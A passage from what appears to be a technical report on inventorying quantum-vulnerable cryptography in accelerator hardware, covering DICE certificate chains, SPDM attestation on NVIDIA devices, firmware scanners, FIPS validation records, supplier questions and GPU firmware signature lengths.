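The last two certificates follow a design called DICE. Each DICE chip starts with a unique secret. At boot, it combines this secret with a hash of the first replaceable firmware to derive a new secret and a key pair. That firmware does the same for the next stage. Any change to the firmware changes its hash and therefore the keys, so the key in L6 can change after a firmware update even though the card is the same.

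The owner can read each certificate with an ordinary certificate tool, and should check all six rather than copy "P-384" into every entry. The negotiated algorithm is for the key in L6, and an issuer further up the chain could have signed with a different one. The firmware hashes are harder to extract. BlueField-3 follows a draft of the DICE standard and stores its hashes under an identifier that the published registry assigns to a different structure, so a general-purpose parser may misread them. A script written for this card may also fail on others. According to NVIDIA, the chain on a ConnectX-7 network card runs to L7 and contains three firmware hashes.

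The hash functions can look inconsistent too. NVIDIA's example Redfish reply for the BlueField lists SHA-512, while NVIDIA's SPDM page lists SHA-384. Both are probably right, because SPDM lets a device use one hash function for the protocol and another for measurements. The inventory should have a field for each.

Owners can download root certificates for BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7 from NVIDIA Device Identity Services (NDIS), a public certificate service. An SPDM reply includes a hash of the root certificate, which the owner should check against the downloaded copy. BlueField-3 uses SHA-384, so the owner needs to compute a SHA-384 hash of that copy. A published fingerprint may use another function. For example, the fingerprints in NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate*, which covers the identity certificates for a newer switch tray, are SHA-256. That page doesn't list the certificates'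 algorithms, so the owner has to download the certificates to find out.

The service also reports whether a certificate is good, revoked or unknown, which fills the certificate's `state` field in a CBOM. An automated search of the output could easily mistake SHA-1 for the signature hash. SHA-1 appears repeatedly in the example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, but only to identify the certificate being checked, and the signatures use ECDSA on P-384 with SHA-384. The same example includes a certificate named after GH100, the chip in NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. This certificate belongs to a server that answers status queries, so its P-384 key is not evidence of what the GPU's boot ROM uses. It also expired on 31 October 2026, which is a good reason to collect live certificates instead of copying values from a manual.

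### External roots and reference manifests

A full collection from a BlueField card includes a second certificate chain, from the external root of trust for the card's BMC. NVIDIA says owners can read the chains of the external roots of trust on its switch trays through SPDM, Redfish or NVUE (the switch's management interface).

On one of these trays, a single command lists all five external roots and the hash function each one uses. The output is reliable only if someone has first made the roots generate measurements. Until then, the detailed fields for the hash and signature algorithms contain "None", and the version is "unknown". An NVIDIA manual for an earlier software version shows "None" for all five roots even in the summary. A script that copied this value would wrongly record that the five chips use no cryptography.

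The owner can match firmware hashes to a release using NVIDIA's reference manifests, each of which lists the expected measurements for one product and firmware version. IETF queried NVIDIA's public manifest service for ConnectX-7 firmware 28.39.4082 and got five measurements (one configuration value and four SHA-512 hashes). NVIDIA planned to offer the BlueField-3 manifests through the same service from April 2025.

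These manifests have their own certificate chain and inventory entry. To check one, the owner:

1. downloads the signer's certificate from the link inside the manifest
2. compares the certificate's SHA-256 hash with the one in the manifest
3. uses the certificate's public key to check the manifest's signature
4. follows the chain from that certificate through an intermediate authority to NVIDIA's manifest root

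The fourth step matters most because an attacker who writes a false manifest can also make a false certificate and put its correct hash in the manifest, which would then pass the first three steps.

NVIDIA's manifests include only measurements that affect security, so a device may report others that its manifest doesn't cover. Some measurements help check the collection itself. In one NVIDIA table for network devices, measurement 15 repeats the firmware hash from L5 and measurement 16 repeats the next one. If they don't match the certificates, the owner's parser may be faulty. Measurement 14 in the same table shows whether anyone has applied a debug token, and NVIDIA expects all its bits to be zero. A card with an active debug token may not behave as its inventory entry describes.

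### Searching firmware and software

Device queries won't find the cryptography in a BMC's web server, a GPU driver or the software that schedules jobs across the fleet. Owners can look for it with static scanners, binary analysis and network scans.

A static scanner reads source code, configuration files and certificates without running anything. Näther and Hirsch built one called Crypsy, which they describe in *Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them* (2026). It recognises key files by name, parses certificates, searches source code for calls to cryptographic libraries, and reads server settings and lists of software dependencies. Its 148 detection rules are separate from the program, so users can add rules without changing it. Another 66 rules check what it finds for known weaknesses. Crypsy writes its results as a CycloneDX 1.7 CBOM.

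Näther and Hirsch tested Crypsy on a benchmark with 197 known uses of cryptography. Crypsy reported 150 findings, of which 130 were correct, for a precision of 0.87. It found 130 of the 197 known uses, for a recall of 0.66. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.75.

| What the scanner searched for | Known uses | Found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and other secret values | 17 | 17 | 0.94 |
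| Certificates and similar files | 14 | 7 | 0.61 |
| Calls in Ruby code | 78 | 30 | 0.51 |
| Calls in Go code | 70 | 62 | 0.92 |
| Configuration settings | 18 | 14 | 0.78 |
| All | 197 | 130 | 0.75 |

Of the 67 uses the scanner missed, 43 were differences in counting, mostly in Ruby, where the scanner reports an encryption object once and the benchmark counts every call to it. Excluding those 43 raises recall to 0.84 and F1 to 0.86. When Näther and Hirsch counted distinct components instead of individual uses, the scanner found 46 of 48. That figure is more relevant to an inventory, which needs only one entry per component, but a programmer replacing an algorithm needs to find every use.

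The certificate result is a bigger concern for a hardware inventory, and the paper reports it inconsistently. The text mentions two missed certificates or similar files and no false findings. But a recall of 0.50 on 14 items means the scanner missed seven, and a precision of 0.78 on nine findings means two were wrong.

Näther and Hirsch also ran the scanner on ten services they operate, including GitLab and PostgreSQL. It searched 57,610 files in under six minutes and found 370 cryptographic components, 52 of which used RSA or elliptic curves and would need replacing. A manual review found no false detections, although 43 of the components were in test files. The scanner also found everything on a list the researchers had compiled by hand, but they say the list was incomplete, so the scanner may have missed other components. Its warnings about weaknesses were much less reliable, and only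 about 30% called for action. The scanner can't determine, for example, whether a program uses SHA-1 to protect a password or just to name a cached file.

Crypsy scored an F1 of 0.92 on Go code, compared with 0.66 for CBOMkit, an open-source tool. The scores were closer, at 0.83 and 0.72, when the test covered only the libraries listed as supported by CBOMkit. The benchmark may favour Crypsy because Näther and Hirsch wrote both, although they prepared the correct answers separately.

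Crypsy's language coverage is a more serious limit for accelerator fleets. The scanner covers Ruby and Go, but vendors write most firmware in C or C++ and rarely publish the source. An owner could use Crypsy on fleet-management software written in Go, but not on GPU or BMC firmware.

Simple text searches work in any language, but they return far too many matches. Hess searched the source code of OpenSSL 3.6.1, a widely used cryptographic library, and got 74 hits for `secp256r1` and 433 for `md5`. MD5 is a hash function that cryptographers broke in 2004, and few servers still rely on it for security. The hits show that OpenSSL contains code or text about MD5, but not that any program on a server uses it, so in a CBOM they support a `provides` link but not a `dependsOn` link. A search for `secp256r1` can also miss references to that curve, because OpenSSL often calls it `prime256v1`.

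Binary analysis works on compiled programs and firmware images when the source isn't available. The simplest tools look for constants that an algorithm needs, such as the parameters of P-384 or the starting values of SHA-256. More advanced ones trace how data moves through the program and compare the pattern with known algorithms, which also works for some proprietary ciphers. Näther and Hirsch cite such tools for IoT firmware and for finding quantum-vulnerable code in compiled programs. None of these tools can read an image that the vendor has encrypted. As with a text search, finding an algorithm doesn't prove that the device uses it.

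A firmware image also contains its own signature, whose length can help identify the algorithm. In SPDM's format, for example, an RSA-3072 signature takes 384 bytes and a P-384 signature takes 96. But a 64-byte signature could be P-256, Ed25519 or the Chinese standard SM2. Vendors may also use other encodings or add padding, so the owner needs to know the image's format to be sure.

A network scanner connects to each service and records the protocol version, the certificate and the algorithms the two sides agree on. This is good evidence of use because the server has just used those algorithms. As with SPDM, the scanner records only the selected algorithms unless it reconnects with different offers. An owner can also record existing traffic without making any connections, but TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's certificate, so the recording shows the key exchange but not the algorithm that proves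 the server's identity.

These methods work best together. If a static scan finds P-256 code in a BMC's firmware and a network scan then receives a P-256 certificate from the BMC's web server, the owner has evidence that the BMC both contains the code and uses it.

### Why the boot ROM stays hidden

The inventory doesn't show how a BlueField-3's boot ROM checks the first piece of firmware, even after the owner has collected and verified all six of the device's certificates and matched the firmware hashes to a release.

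The hash in L5 seems to come closest, because it covers the first replaceable firmware, which the ROM loads. But computing a hash and checking a signature are separate steps. If the ROM measures the firmware with SHA-384, the hash in L5 would be the same whether the ROM verifies the firmware with RSA, ECDSA or LMS, or doesn't check a signature at all.

An owner could load an image with a damaged signature. If the card rejected it, that would show that some check exists, but not which algorithm it uses or whether the ROM or later firmware performed it. The test could also leave the card unable to start. The signature inside a genuine image is better evidence of the algorithm, provided the owner can establish that the ROM checks it. It still doesn't show whether the ROM accepts other algorithms.

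The outcome for firmware verification therefore stays "unknown". The owner should record which images and documents someone has already checked, so that the next person doesn't repeat the search and the owner can ask the supplier a specific question.

### Duplicates and outdated firmware

A single card can appear several times in the results. The server's BMC may report it as a network card, the card's own BMC may report its two roots of trust, and the operating system may list it again. If two tools each report every card in a fleet of 8,000, the owner starts with 16,000 records.

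Serial numbers help to merge these records, but tools don't always report them in the same form. Records can also be matched by the key in the certificate that contains the hardware identity, which stays the same whatever firmware the device runs. DMTF recommends that manufacturers mark this certificate. On a BlueField-3, the key in L4 is the natural choice, since that certificate dates from production. The leaf certificate is less reliable because its key can change when the firmware does. A hash of the whole chain is even less reliable, because some signature algorithms include random data, so a card that regenerates its certificates at boot can produce a different hash each time even if its firmware hasn't changed.

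Two certificates can cover the same key, because a device may keep one key pair for each algorithm and have both the vendor and the owner certify it. The inventory should then list one key with two issuers. Otherwise, the owner may replace its own certificate and think the old key is gone.

After merging the records, the owner can check that all devices of one type are alike. If 7,990 cards have the same firmware hash and ten have another, those ten may have missed an update or may be a different hardware revision, because the hash in L5 also covers the hardware configuration.

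Firmware on disk or in flash may not be the firmware that is running. SPDM allows some devices to return measurements from their last reset, so an owner who queries a device right after an update may get the old hash. The safest order is to install the update, reset the device and then collect the measurements. Backup copies also belong in the inventory, because an old one with a weak signature check could come back into use after a failed update. AMD's Alveo MA35D, a video-processing accelerator, reports hashes for ten firmware images, including active and backup copies, according to Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation*.

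### Rented machines

A customer who rents a virtual machine usually can't reach the server's BMC or its management bus. The TPM the customer sees is often software run by the cloud provider, with a certificate from the provider, so its algorithm shows nothing about the physical TPM. The customer may still be able to get signed reports from the CPU and GPU if both support confidential computing. The customer depends on the provider for evidence about the network cards, switches and external roots.

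The customer can at least ask for better evidence than a spreadsheet. A Redfish request for measurements takes a random number from the caller, so the customer could choose the number and have the provider run the query and pass on the signed reply. A valid reply shows that a genuine device signed it after the customer chose the number, but not that the device is in the customer's server, because the provider could send the request to a different server. This risk is small for an ordinary customer, but a government using the same method to check on a chip owner would need to rule it out.

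### Devices that don't answer

A device may fail to respond for several reasons, few of which are evidence about its boot ROM. Certificate support is optional in SPDM, and some devices don't support SPDM at all. Others need newer firmware. NVIDIA added SPDM attestation to ConnectX-7 cards in firmware 28.33.4030, and it works only on secure versions of the card that have production certificates. Two cards with the same product name can therefore give different results. Drives may not respond because the standard for carrying SPDM over storage protocols dates only from June 2025.

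The Alveo MA35D supports neither challenges nor signatures, so anyone who controls the connection could forge its replies. The card also reports SHA-384 as its measurement hash but calculates the hashes with SHA3-384, a different function with the same output length. A collector that relied on the reported algorithm would label the hashes wrongly, and any SHA-384 hashes it computed from the firmware for comparison would not match.

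A single "failed" status would hide these differences. Each device's entry should instead have one of the following:

- Not queried: the owner has no access or hasn't tried.
- No answer: the owner tried, and the entry gives the method, date and firmware version.
- Unsigned answer: the device reported values but couldn't prove them.
- Signed answer, chain not verified: the signature is valid, but the owner hasn't traced the certificates to a trusted root.
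- Verified: both the signature and the certificate chain passed.

An owner can then retry the "no answer" devices after a firmware update, and won't mistake silence for the absence of quantum-vulnerable cryptography.

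## Getting answers from suppliers and validation records

After an owner has queried every device and scanned every firmware image, most of the inventory's entries for firmware verification will still be "unknown". The owner has to ask each chip's designers which algorithm its boot ROM uses. For some chips, the public records of a US government testing programme also contain part of the answer.

### Questions for suppliers

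The 2023 factsheet from CISA, the NSA and NIST told organisations to ask vendors about cryptography embedded in their products. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Post-quantum questions to ask your vendors* (2026) lists 31 questions, with notes on what a good answer contains. Several suit chips well. These cover whether any cryptography is "hardcoded, fixed or hardware bound", how the product verifies its firmware, whether the boot process can change to post-quantum signatures, and which components need replacing.

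But the questions have to work for every kind of product, so a chip vendor can answer them without giving the facts an inventory needs. The Australian Signals Directorate looks for a clear description of the signing mechanism used in firmware verification, "such as Secure Boot". A vendor could describe Secure Boot at length without naming an algorithm. It could also truthfully call its boot process updatable because the later firmware can be updated, even though the ROM will always check ECDSA signatures.

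Another question is when the vendor will stop using hybrids of old and new algorithms. For a boot ROM that requires both an ECDSA and an LMS signature, the correct answer is "never". This does not weaken security, because a forger would still have to break LMS.

An accelerator owner can turn the official questions into six narrower ones and ask them about each part number and stepping:

1. Which signature algorithm does the boot ROM use to check the first firmware it loads? Please give the curve or key size, the hash function, and every other algorithm the ROM can accept.
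2. Does the chip hold the firmware verification key, or its hash, in ROM, in fuses or somewhere else?
3. How many key slots does the chip have, how many are free, and who can write to them after the chip leaves the factory?
4. Can a firmware update or fuse setting change the algorithm in the boot ROM's check? If so, who can make the change, and can they also make the chip reject the old algorithm?
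5. Which part number and stepping will be the first whose boot ROM requires a post-quantum signature, and when will it ship?
6. What evidence supports these answers, who will sign them, and with whom may the customer share them?

Suppose the owner of the fictional Tern 1 accelerators sends question 4 to Larch Silicon. An evasive answer might be:

> The Tern 1 has a hardware root of trust and supports secure boot. Its firmware is fully updatable, and our roadmap includes NIST-approved post-quantum algorithms.

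Every word of this could be true, but none of it is about the boot ROM. A usable answer might be:

> No. The boot ROM in the Tern 1, stepping A0, accepts only ECDSA on P-384 with SHA-384. No update or fuse setting can change this. This answer does not cover later steppings. Signed by the head of product security, 1 December 2026.

The second answer is worse news, but the owner can now record the outcome as "fixed" and plan a replacement.

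The Australian Signals Directorate advises some patience, since not every vendor can give details at first, and considers a willingness to discuss constraints a good sign. Patience is reasonable for question 5, where plans may change, but a vendor should already be able to answer question 1, because it can't sign firmware for a chip without knowing which signatures the chip accepts.

A server maker may not know what another company's chip does. The owner should ask the server maker to forward the questions to the chip vendor and return the vendor's signed answers rather than a summary.

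### How to read a validation record

FIPS 140-3, a US government standard that Canada also uses, covers cryptographic modules. A module is whatever combination of hardware, firmware and software the vendor submits for testing, and the cryptographic boundary defines what it includes. A laboratory tests the module, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the results and issue a certificate. US federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive data, so vendors who want to sell to them have a reason to get their modules validated.

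The process produces three kinds of public record:

- An algorithm certificate shows that one implementation of an algorithm gave correct answers to NIST's test inputs. It doesn't show what the product uses the algorithm for.
- A module certificate identifies the module and its vendor, and lists the tested algorithms.
- A security policy describes the module in detail, including which algorithm does which job.

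The security policy is the most useful of the three for an inventory. Recent policies share an outline based on *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) Security Policy Requirements*, by Hawes, Calis and Crombie. The owner should look for the "firmware load test", in which the module checks firmware from outside it. The details are usually in the section on loaded firmware and in the list of self-tests.

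Several kinds of device in an accelerator server have validation certificates. NIST (2025) lists one for the cryptographic engine in Nuvoton's NPCT7xx TPMs, and sec-certs, a project that collects certification data, lists one for the security engine on Amazon's Nitro cards. Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA through the process, announced in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the H100 has certificate 5446, at the second of four security levels.

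Validation can take years. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* shows that the H100 entered NIST's list of modules under test on 22 February 2024. NVIDIA's certificate is number 5446. NIST numbers certificates roughly in order, and Amazon's, number 5310, is dated 4 June 2026, so NVIDIA probably waited more than two years.

A supplier may describe a new chip as "in process" for much of its useful life. NVIDIA's Vera PSC module was still under review on 6 November 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026). PSC is NVIDIA's abbreviation for the security engine inside some of its devices. While a module is in process, the buyer can ask the supplier for the draft security policy.

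A buyer should also check that the certificate is for the right device. Vendors usually sign firmware on a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that holds private keys. ExecutiveBiz reports that one HSM, Thales's Luna T7, has passed NIST's tests for ML-DSA, ML-KEM and LMS. A chip vendor that owns one can produce LMS signatures, but the HSM's certificate doesn't show that any chip checks them.

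### Working through AMD's Turin entry

NIST's *Certificate #5085* (2025) covers a security coprocessor in AMD's Turin-generation EPYC server CPUs. NIST validated the module on 22 October 2025. The certificate lists signature verification with ECDSA and RSA, but it gives no curve or key size and doesn't link either algorithm to the firmware check.

The module's security policy (AMD, 2025) describes how the firmware is checked at startup. A ROM component called libROM loads a second piece of firmware, the overlay, from flash memory outside the chip and checks its signature using 4,096-bit RSA-PSS with SHA-384. The public key is inside libROM, and AMD controls the private key. If the check fails, the module stops responding until someone turns the power off.

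A hurried reader could easily copy the wrong algorithm from the same document:

- ECDSA on P-384 is in the algorithm list because the module can sign and verify data for other firmware on the chip.
- RSA-2048 is in the list of self-tests. The module runs this test just before it checks the overlay, but only to confirm that its RSA code works on a known example.
- A SHA-384 hash protects libROM itself. The module compares the hash with a stored value, and no signature is involved.

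The algorithm certificate, A5794, would not show which algorithm or key size the firmware check used either. It covers ECDSA on P-384 and RSA verification with keys from 1,024 to 4,096 bits, and the check could in principle have used any of these.

The policy contains answers to most of the five questions in the test for a non-upgradable root. libROM makes the check and holds the key, and AMD describes libROM as permanently stored in the chip. AMD mentions no spare key slots for this check. It also doesn't state that libROM accepts only RSA, but its lists of approved and non-approved algorithms contain no post-quantum signature. Even if an undocumented setting could switch the check to ECDSA, the check would still be quantum-vulnerable.

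AMD describes a way to install a database of further keys, but the module checks that database with an embedded RSA key, so an attacker who could forge RSA signatures could also forge the database. The owner can reasonably record the overlay check as "fixed", with RSA-4096 as the algorithm and a note that "fixed" is an inference.

This entry covers only one step in the CPU's boot process. AMD's validation boundary includes a small Arm processor, the cryptographic hardware, the random number generator, some fuses and libROM. The hardware parts are all on a single die inside the larger processor package. The policy's diagram also shows parts of the chip that the validation doesn't cover. The policy doesn't explain how the CPU checks the rest of its boot firmware, so that check needs its own entry, marked "unknown" for now.

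Another vendor could exclude the boot ROM by drawing the boundary around a cryptographic engine that starts later. Its certificate might list RSA, ECDSA and LMS, all correctly tested, but provide no evidence about how the chip boots. An owner therefore has to find the boundary in the security policy before using the certificate's algorithm list.

The laboratory atsec tested the module and prepared its security policy for AMD. An owner should therefore treat the policy and the certificate as one piece of evidence, not two independent sources.

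### Matching a certificate to a stepping

The tested chip was an EPYC 9B45 with hardware version C1-1-3D0A and firmware version 003D0306. Ordinary system tools report each CPU's model and stepping, but not the hardware version in that form. The "C1" looks like a stepping, but AMD doesn't explain the code in the policy, so the owner should ask AMD to confirm in writing which steppings the code covers.

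The module can also report its own version, but requests to it go through the chip's internal memory, so an administrator would probably need AMD's help to make one.

NIST (2026) states on its certificates that a product may carry the FIPS label only while it uses the validated version of the module. A later stepping or another Turin model therefore needs its own evidence, even if it contains the same die. The earlier Genoa generation has a separate security policy, which lists a different module version (AMD, 2025).

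The hardware version matters more than the firmware version in determining whether a root is fixed. An overlay update could take a server outside the validated configuration, but it would not change the code or key in libROM. After the certificate expires on 21 October 2030, libROM will still check RSA signatures as it did before.

### Grades of evidence

Suppliers' answers and validation records are two of the eight kinds of evidence an owner is likely to find. The table lists all eight from strongest to weakest.

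| Evidence | What it can show about a root | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Signed vendor statement about a part number | The ROM's algorithm, and that nobody can change it | That the vendor is right |
| Validation record | The algorithm for a firmware check inside the boundary of a tested version | Checks outside the boundary, or other steppings |
| Device certificate | The algorithms of the identity key and of the issuer's signature | How the ROM checks firmware |
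| Published source code | Every algorithm the code accepts, and how it reads the fuses | That the chip contains this code, or how the factory set the fuses |
| Firmware file | Which signatures the vendor attached | Which code checks them, or what else the ROM accepts |
| Research paper | What researchers found on the chips they tested | That other steppings are the same |
| Patent | A design that a company thought worth protecting | That any product uses it |
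| Marketing page | That the vendor advertises a feature, such as secure boot | Usually the algorithm, and whether it can change |

The ranking reflects how far an owner can usually trust each kind of evidence, not how relevant it is to the boot ROM. A device certificate ranks above a firmware file because it is hard to fake and comes from the actual chip. But the firmware file is more useful as evidence about firmware verification, since it contains the signature that some part of the chip presumably checks.

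An owner has to rule out every way of changing a root's algorithm before calling the root non-upgradable, and few kinds of evidence can do this. The vendor can state outright that the algorithm can't be changed. Source code can establish this if the owner also knows that the factory used that code and how the factory set the fuses. A validation record can help if its algorithm lists are complete, as in the Turin example. A thousand firmware files with ECDSA signatures would show only that the vendor has used ECDSA so far.

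The ranking has exceptions. If researchers extract the ROM's code from the owner's exact stepping and publish it, their paper outweighs a vendor statement that contradicts it. A vendor statement that names no part number is only slightly better evidence than a marketing page, even if it is signed. The owner can record the kind of evidence behind each fact in the note of a CycloneDX citation.

Sources that seem to conflict may both be right. For example, a vendor may state that its ROM accepts only ECDSA, while its latest firmware files also contain LMS signatures. Firmware that runs after the ROM may check the LMS signatures, so the owner should ask the vendor which code checks each signature before changing the inventory entry.

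### The dispute over confidentiality

Suppliers may withhold these details because they could help an attacker choose a target or show competitors when the next chip is due. A signed statement that turns out to be wrong could also lead to a lawsuit. If the supplier licensed its root of trust from another company, the licence may forbid disclosure.

Buyers can reply that an algorithm's name is not much of a secret. Cryptographers have long designed systems assuming that an attacker knows everything except the key, and a firmware file often reveals the signature algorithm. AMD has published the algorithm, key size and key location for the overlay check in Turin, and OpenTitan publishes its whole design. A public list of chips with unfixable roots would save an attacker some work, but owners need the same facts to decide what to isolate or replace.

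Suppliers have a stronger case for withholding fuse maps, debugging procedures and the dates of future products, but a buyer can settle questions 1 and 4 without them. A supplier can address the other two objections by drafting its answer carefully. It can limit its statement to one stepping and date, and can ask its licensor for permission to name an algorithm.

A common compromise is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), under which the supplier answers and the buyer promises not to share the answers. The buyer can then complete its own inventory. But unless the agreement allows it, the buyer can't show the relevant entries to an outside auditor, customers who rent the machines, or a government that wants to verify what the chips report. Two buyers who received different answers about the same chip might also never find out.

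Before signing, a buyer can ask for the right to share the answers with auditors, regulators and its own customers, and to publish at least the algorithm and whether anyone can change it. The buyer should also mark the confidential entries in its inventory. Otherwise, someone may accidentally break the agreement by including them in a CBOM for a customer.

FIPS validation is a partial model for getting better answers from suppliers. The laboratory can examine confidential documents, while the public gets a security policy that AMD labels "non-proprietary". A laboratory could examine boot ROMs the same way and publish only the algorithm, the result of the test for a non-upgradable root, and the steppings it examined.

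Buyers have the most influence before they pay. For hardware already in use, Forrester's *Use The New Executive Order As A Canary For Enterprise PQC Migration* predicts that CBOMs "will likely be unobtainable", which would leave owners to accept the risk, upgrade the firmware or replace the machine. A firmware upgrade would not help if the root cannot be upgraded.

US purchasing rules may strengthen buyers' position for new hardware. According to Forrester, the executive order of June 2026 gives the council that writes federal purchasing rules until 19 December 2026 to propose requiring covered contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The order also gives CISA and NIST until 19 March 2027 to publish the minimum contents of a CBOM. If that minimum doesn't include whether an algorithm can be changed, a vendor could deliver a compliant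 CBOM without disclosing a root that can't be upgraded.

NDAs also make a vendor's public silence hard to interpret. The vendor may have told every large customer what its boot ROM checks, or told nobody, and the public documents would look the same either way. An outsider who finds no published algorithm for a chip can conclude only that the vendor hasn't disclosed it publicly.

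## What public evidence shows about NVIDIA GPU generations

Anyone can learn a good deal about the cryptography in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs without signing an NDA. NVIDIA has published the type of device identity key in its H100, and its engineers have revealed the lengths of the firmware signatures for five recent chips in emails about a Linux driver. We can identify the signature algorithms from these lengths with fair confidence. But the GPU loads this firmware after its boot ROM has made a separate check, so the signatures don't show whether the GPU has a non-upgradable elliptic-curve root.

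The generations, from oldest to newest, are Ampere (which includes the A100), Hopper (the H100), Blackwell and Rubin.

### NVIDIA's own account

Confidential computing protects data while a chip processes it, even from the people who run the machine. It depends on secure boot and attestation, so NVIDIA's documents about it are a good source on how its GPUs start. The main one is the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025). NVIDIA first issued it in July 2023 and revised it in August 2025 to cover Blackwell.

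According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, each GPU has a root of trust on the chip and a key in its fuses. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and once the firmware has loaded, the hardware stops anyone from changing it until the next reset. They don't name the algorithms, which they call "beyond the scope of this document".

It is also unclear which key is in the fuses, because a single sentence covers verifying the fused key, the GPU's identity and its firmware. The fuses could hold the device identity key, the firmware verification key (or its hash), or both, so an owner can't use this sentence to record in an inventory where the firmware verification key is stored.

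*Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a set of slides, lists "PKC Firmware Authentication" among Hopper's security features. PKC almost certainly stands for public-key cryptography. That rules out a purely symmetric check, in which the chip would need the same secret key that NVIDIA uses. The algorithm could still be RSA, ECDSA or LMS.

### The boot chain from Hopper onwards

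In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu, Stephen and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University pieced together how the H100 starts. They revised their account a year later in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. NVIDIA's kernel driver is open source, so they could add code to it and record what it sent to the GPU. For closed-source software, they substituted modified libraries that logged its activity. They could not observe the firmware inside the GPU.

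In their reconstruction, the GPU starts in five steps:

1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU, starts from its boot ROM, which authenticates the FSP's firmware. If the board has an external root of trust, a Microchip chip called the CEC1736, that chip authenticates the same firmware too.
2. The driver sends the FSP a "chain of trust" message. It contains the memory address of the next piece of firmware, the GSP-FMC, together with a hash, a public key and a signature.
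3. The FSP checks the signature and lets the GSP-FMC start on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU.
4. The GSP-FMC loads and checks the GSP's main firmware.
5. The GSP starts the Secure Processor (SEC2), which decrypts and verifies data that arrives from the CPU during confidential computing.

These steps and the related findings don't all rest on the same kind of evidence.

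| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| The order of the processors, and the two checks on the FSP's firmware | A forum post by an NVIDIA engineer |
| The contents of the chain-of-trust message | The driver's open source code |
| The GPU's chain of five certificates | Certificates that the researchers extracted from an H100 |
| SEC2's exclusive access to the device identity key | NVIDIA patents |
| How the GSP checks SEC2's firmware | Speculation |

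The first row is the most important for an inventory, and the researchers could not test it. It shows that the boot ROM authenticates the FSP's firmware, but not which algorithm the boot ROM uses.

Gu and colleagues suggest that the GSP verifies SEC2's firmware with a public key in hardware or one-time-programmable memory, but they label this as speculation. The later paper drops the suggestion and calls the handover between the two processors opaque, so an owner shouldn't record the earlier guess as a finding.

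The researchers' sources also conflict on which processor handles attestation: it is SEC2 in NVIDIA's patents and the FSP in the 2023 slides. The researchers think this makes no difference to security, because users have to trust both processors anyway. It matters for an inventory because moving attestation to a post-quantum algorithm would mean updating the processor that signs the reports, and the owner would have to know which one that is.

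The researchers concluded from the driver's code that the GSP can also start through SEC2 on Blackwell. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* covers Hopper and Blackwell together and describes no role for SEC2 in starting the GSP. Both accounts may be correct, but for different chips. In the forum thread *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, a user of one of NVIDIA's small AI computers posted a log in which the driver waits for SEC2's secure boot and then aborts. The driver function's name ends in "GB20B", evidently the chip's internal code. An owner may therefore need the exact chip code, not just the generation, to work out which processor makes a check.

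### The device identity key

NVIDIA discloses the most about the H100. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, NVIDIA describes a "device-unique ECC-384 key pair" and says each H100 has its private identity key in its fuses.

"ECC-384" means a 384-bit elliptic curve. NVIDIA doesn't name the curve in that post, but P-384 is by far the most likely, since NVIDIA also uses it for attestation on its BlueField-3 cards. An owner can check by fetching the GPU's certificate with `nvidia-smi`, NVIDIA's command-line tool, and reading the curve's name.

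The owner should read the whole certificate chain while doing so, because NVIDIA's post misleadingly describes the device identity certificate as signed with the device's own key. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an NVIDIA certificate authority called the Provisioner CA signs that certificate, and the device's key signs the next one down, for the attestation key. "ECC-384" therefore fills in the entry for device identity but not the one for certificate issuance. The chain runs from a root certificate through model and provisioner certificates to the device identity and attestation certificates. The GPU supplies the last two and the driver the other three.

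According to the later paper, the GPU derives the attestation key, which signs reports, from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The 2025 version mentions measurements of the chip's security fuses instead of its firmware. If the later paper is right, a firmware update can change the key, as it can on a BlueField-3.

The identity key can't change, so its inventory entry is fixed. New firmware could perhaps generate an ML-DSA attestation key, but the fused elliptic-curve key would still have to sign it. An attacker who had computed the fused private key could sign a false attestation key too. NVIDIA could avoid this by certifying the new key directly, but only while it could still be sure which GPU it was communicating with.

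The evidence for other generations is thinner. Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm a fused key on Blackwell without giving its type. One could reasonably guess that NVIDIA kept the H100's curve, but this is unconfirmed. Attestation barely existed as a product on Ampere. An answer in the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* describes Ampere's SPDM support as closer to a proof of concept. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud likewise rate the A100's attestation as "partial", although their diagram shows key fuses on the chip.

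### Signature lengths in a Linux driver

The best public evidence about firmware signatures comes from a disagreement over how many bytes to reserve for them. Nova-core is an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, and NVIDIA engineers write much of it. The driver has to send the chain-of-trust message to the FSP, so its developers need to know how long the public key and signature can be.

The driver code once reserved 97 bytes for the key and 96 for the signature, with comments giving these as the sizes for the GB202 chip "(not 384!)". In a patch dated 5 February 2026, John Hubbard (2026) replaced both numbers with 384 and labelled them as RSA sizes, but let the driver accept shorter values.

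The question came up again on 2 June. Alexandre Courbot argued that the keys and signatures were RSA-3072, which always takes 384 bytes, and was surprised that a comment allowed anything shorter. Timur Tabi suggested that the short ones might be RSA-2048. Hubbard recalled repeatedly finding a shorter length on one GPU architecture, but wanted to check. The next day Tabi (2026) settled the matter by listing the actual lengths in bytes:

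| Chip | Hash | Signature | Public key |
|---|---|---|---|
| gh100 | 48 | 384 | 384 |
| gb100 | 48 | 96 | 97 |
| gb10b | 48 | 384 | 384 |
| gb202 | 48 | 96 | 97 |
| gr100 | 48 | 96 | 97 |

He put five question marks after the number 97 and said he would ask colleagues. He didn't name an algorithm.

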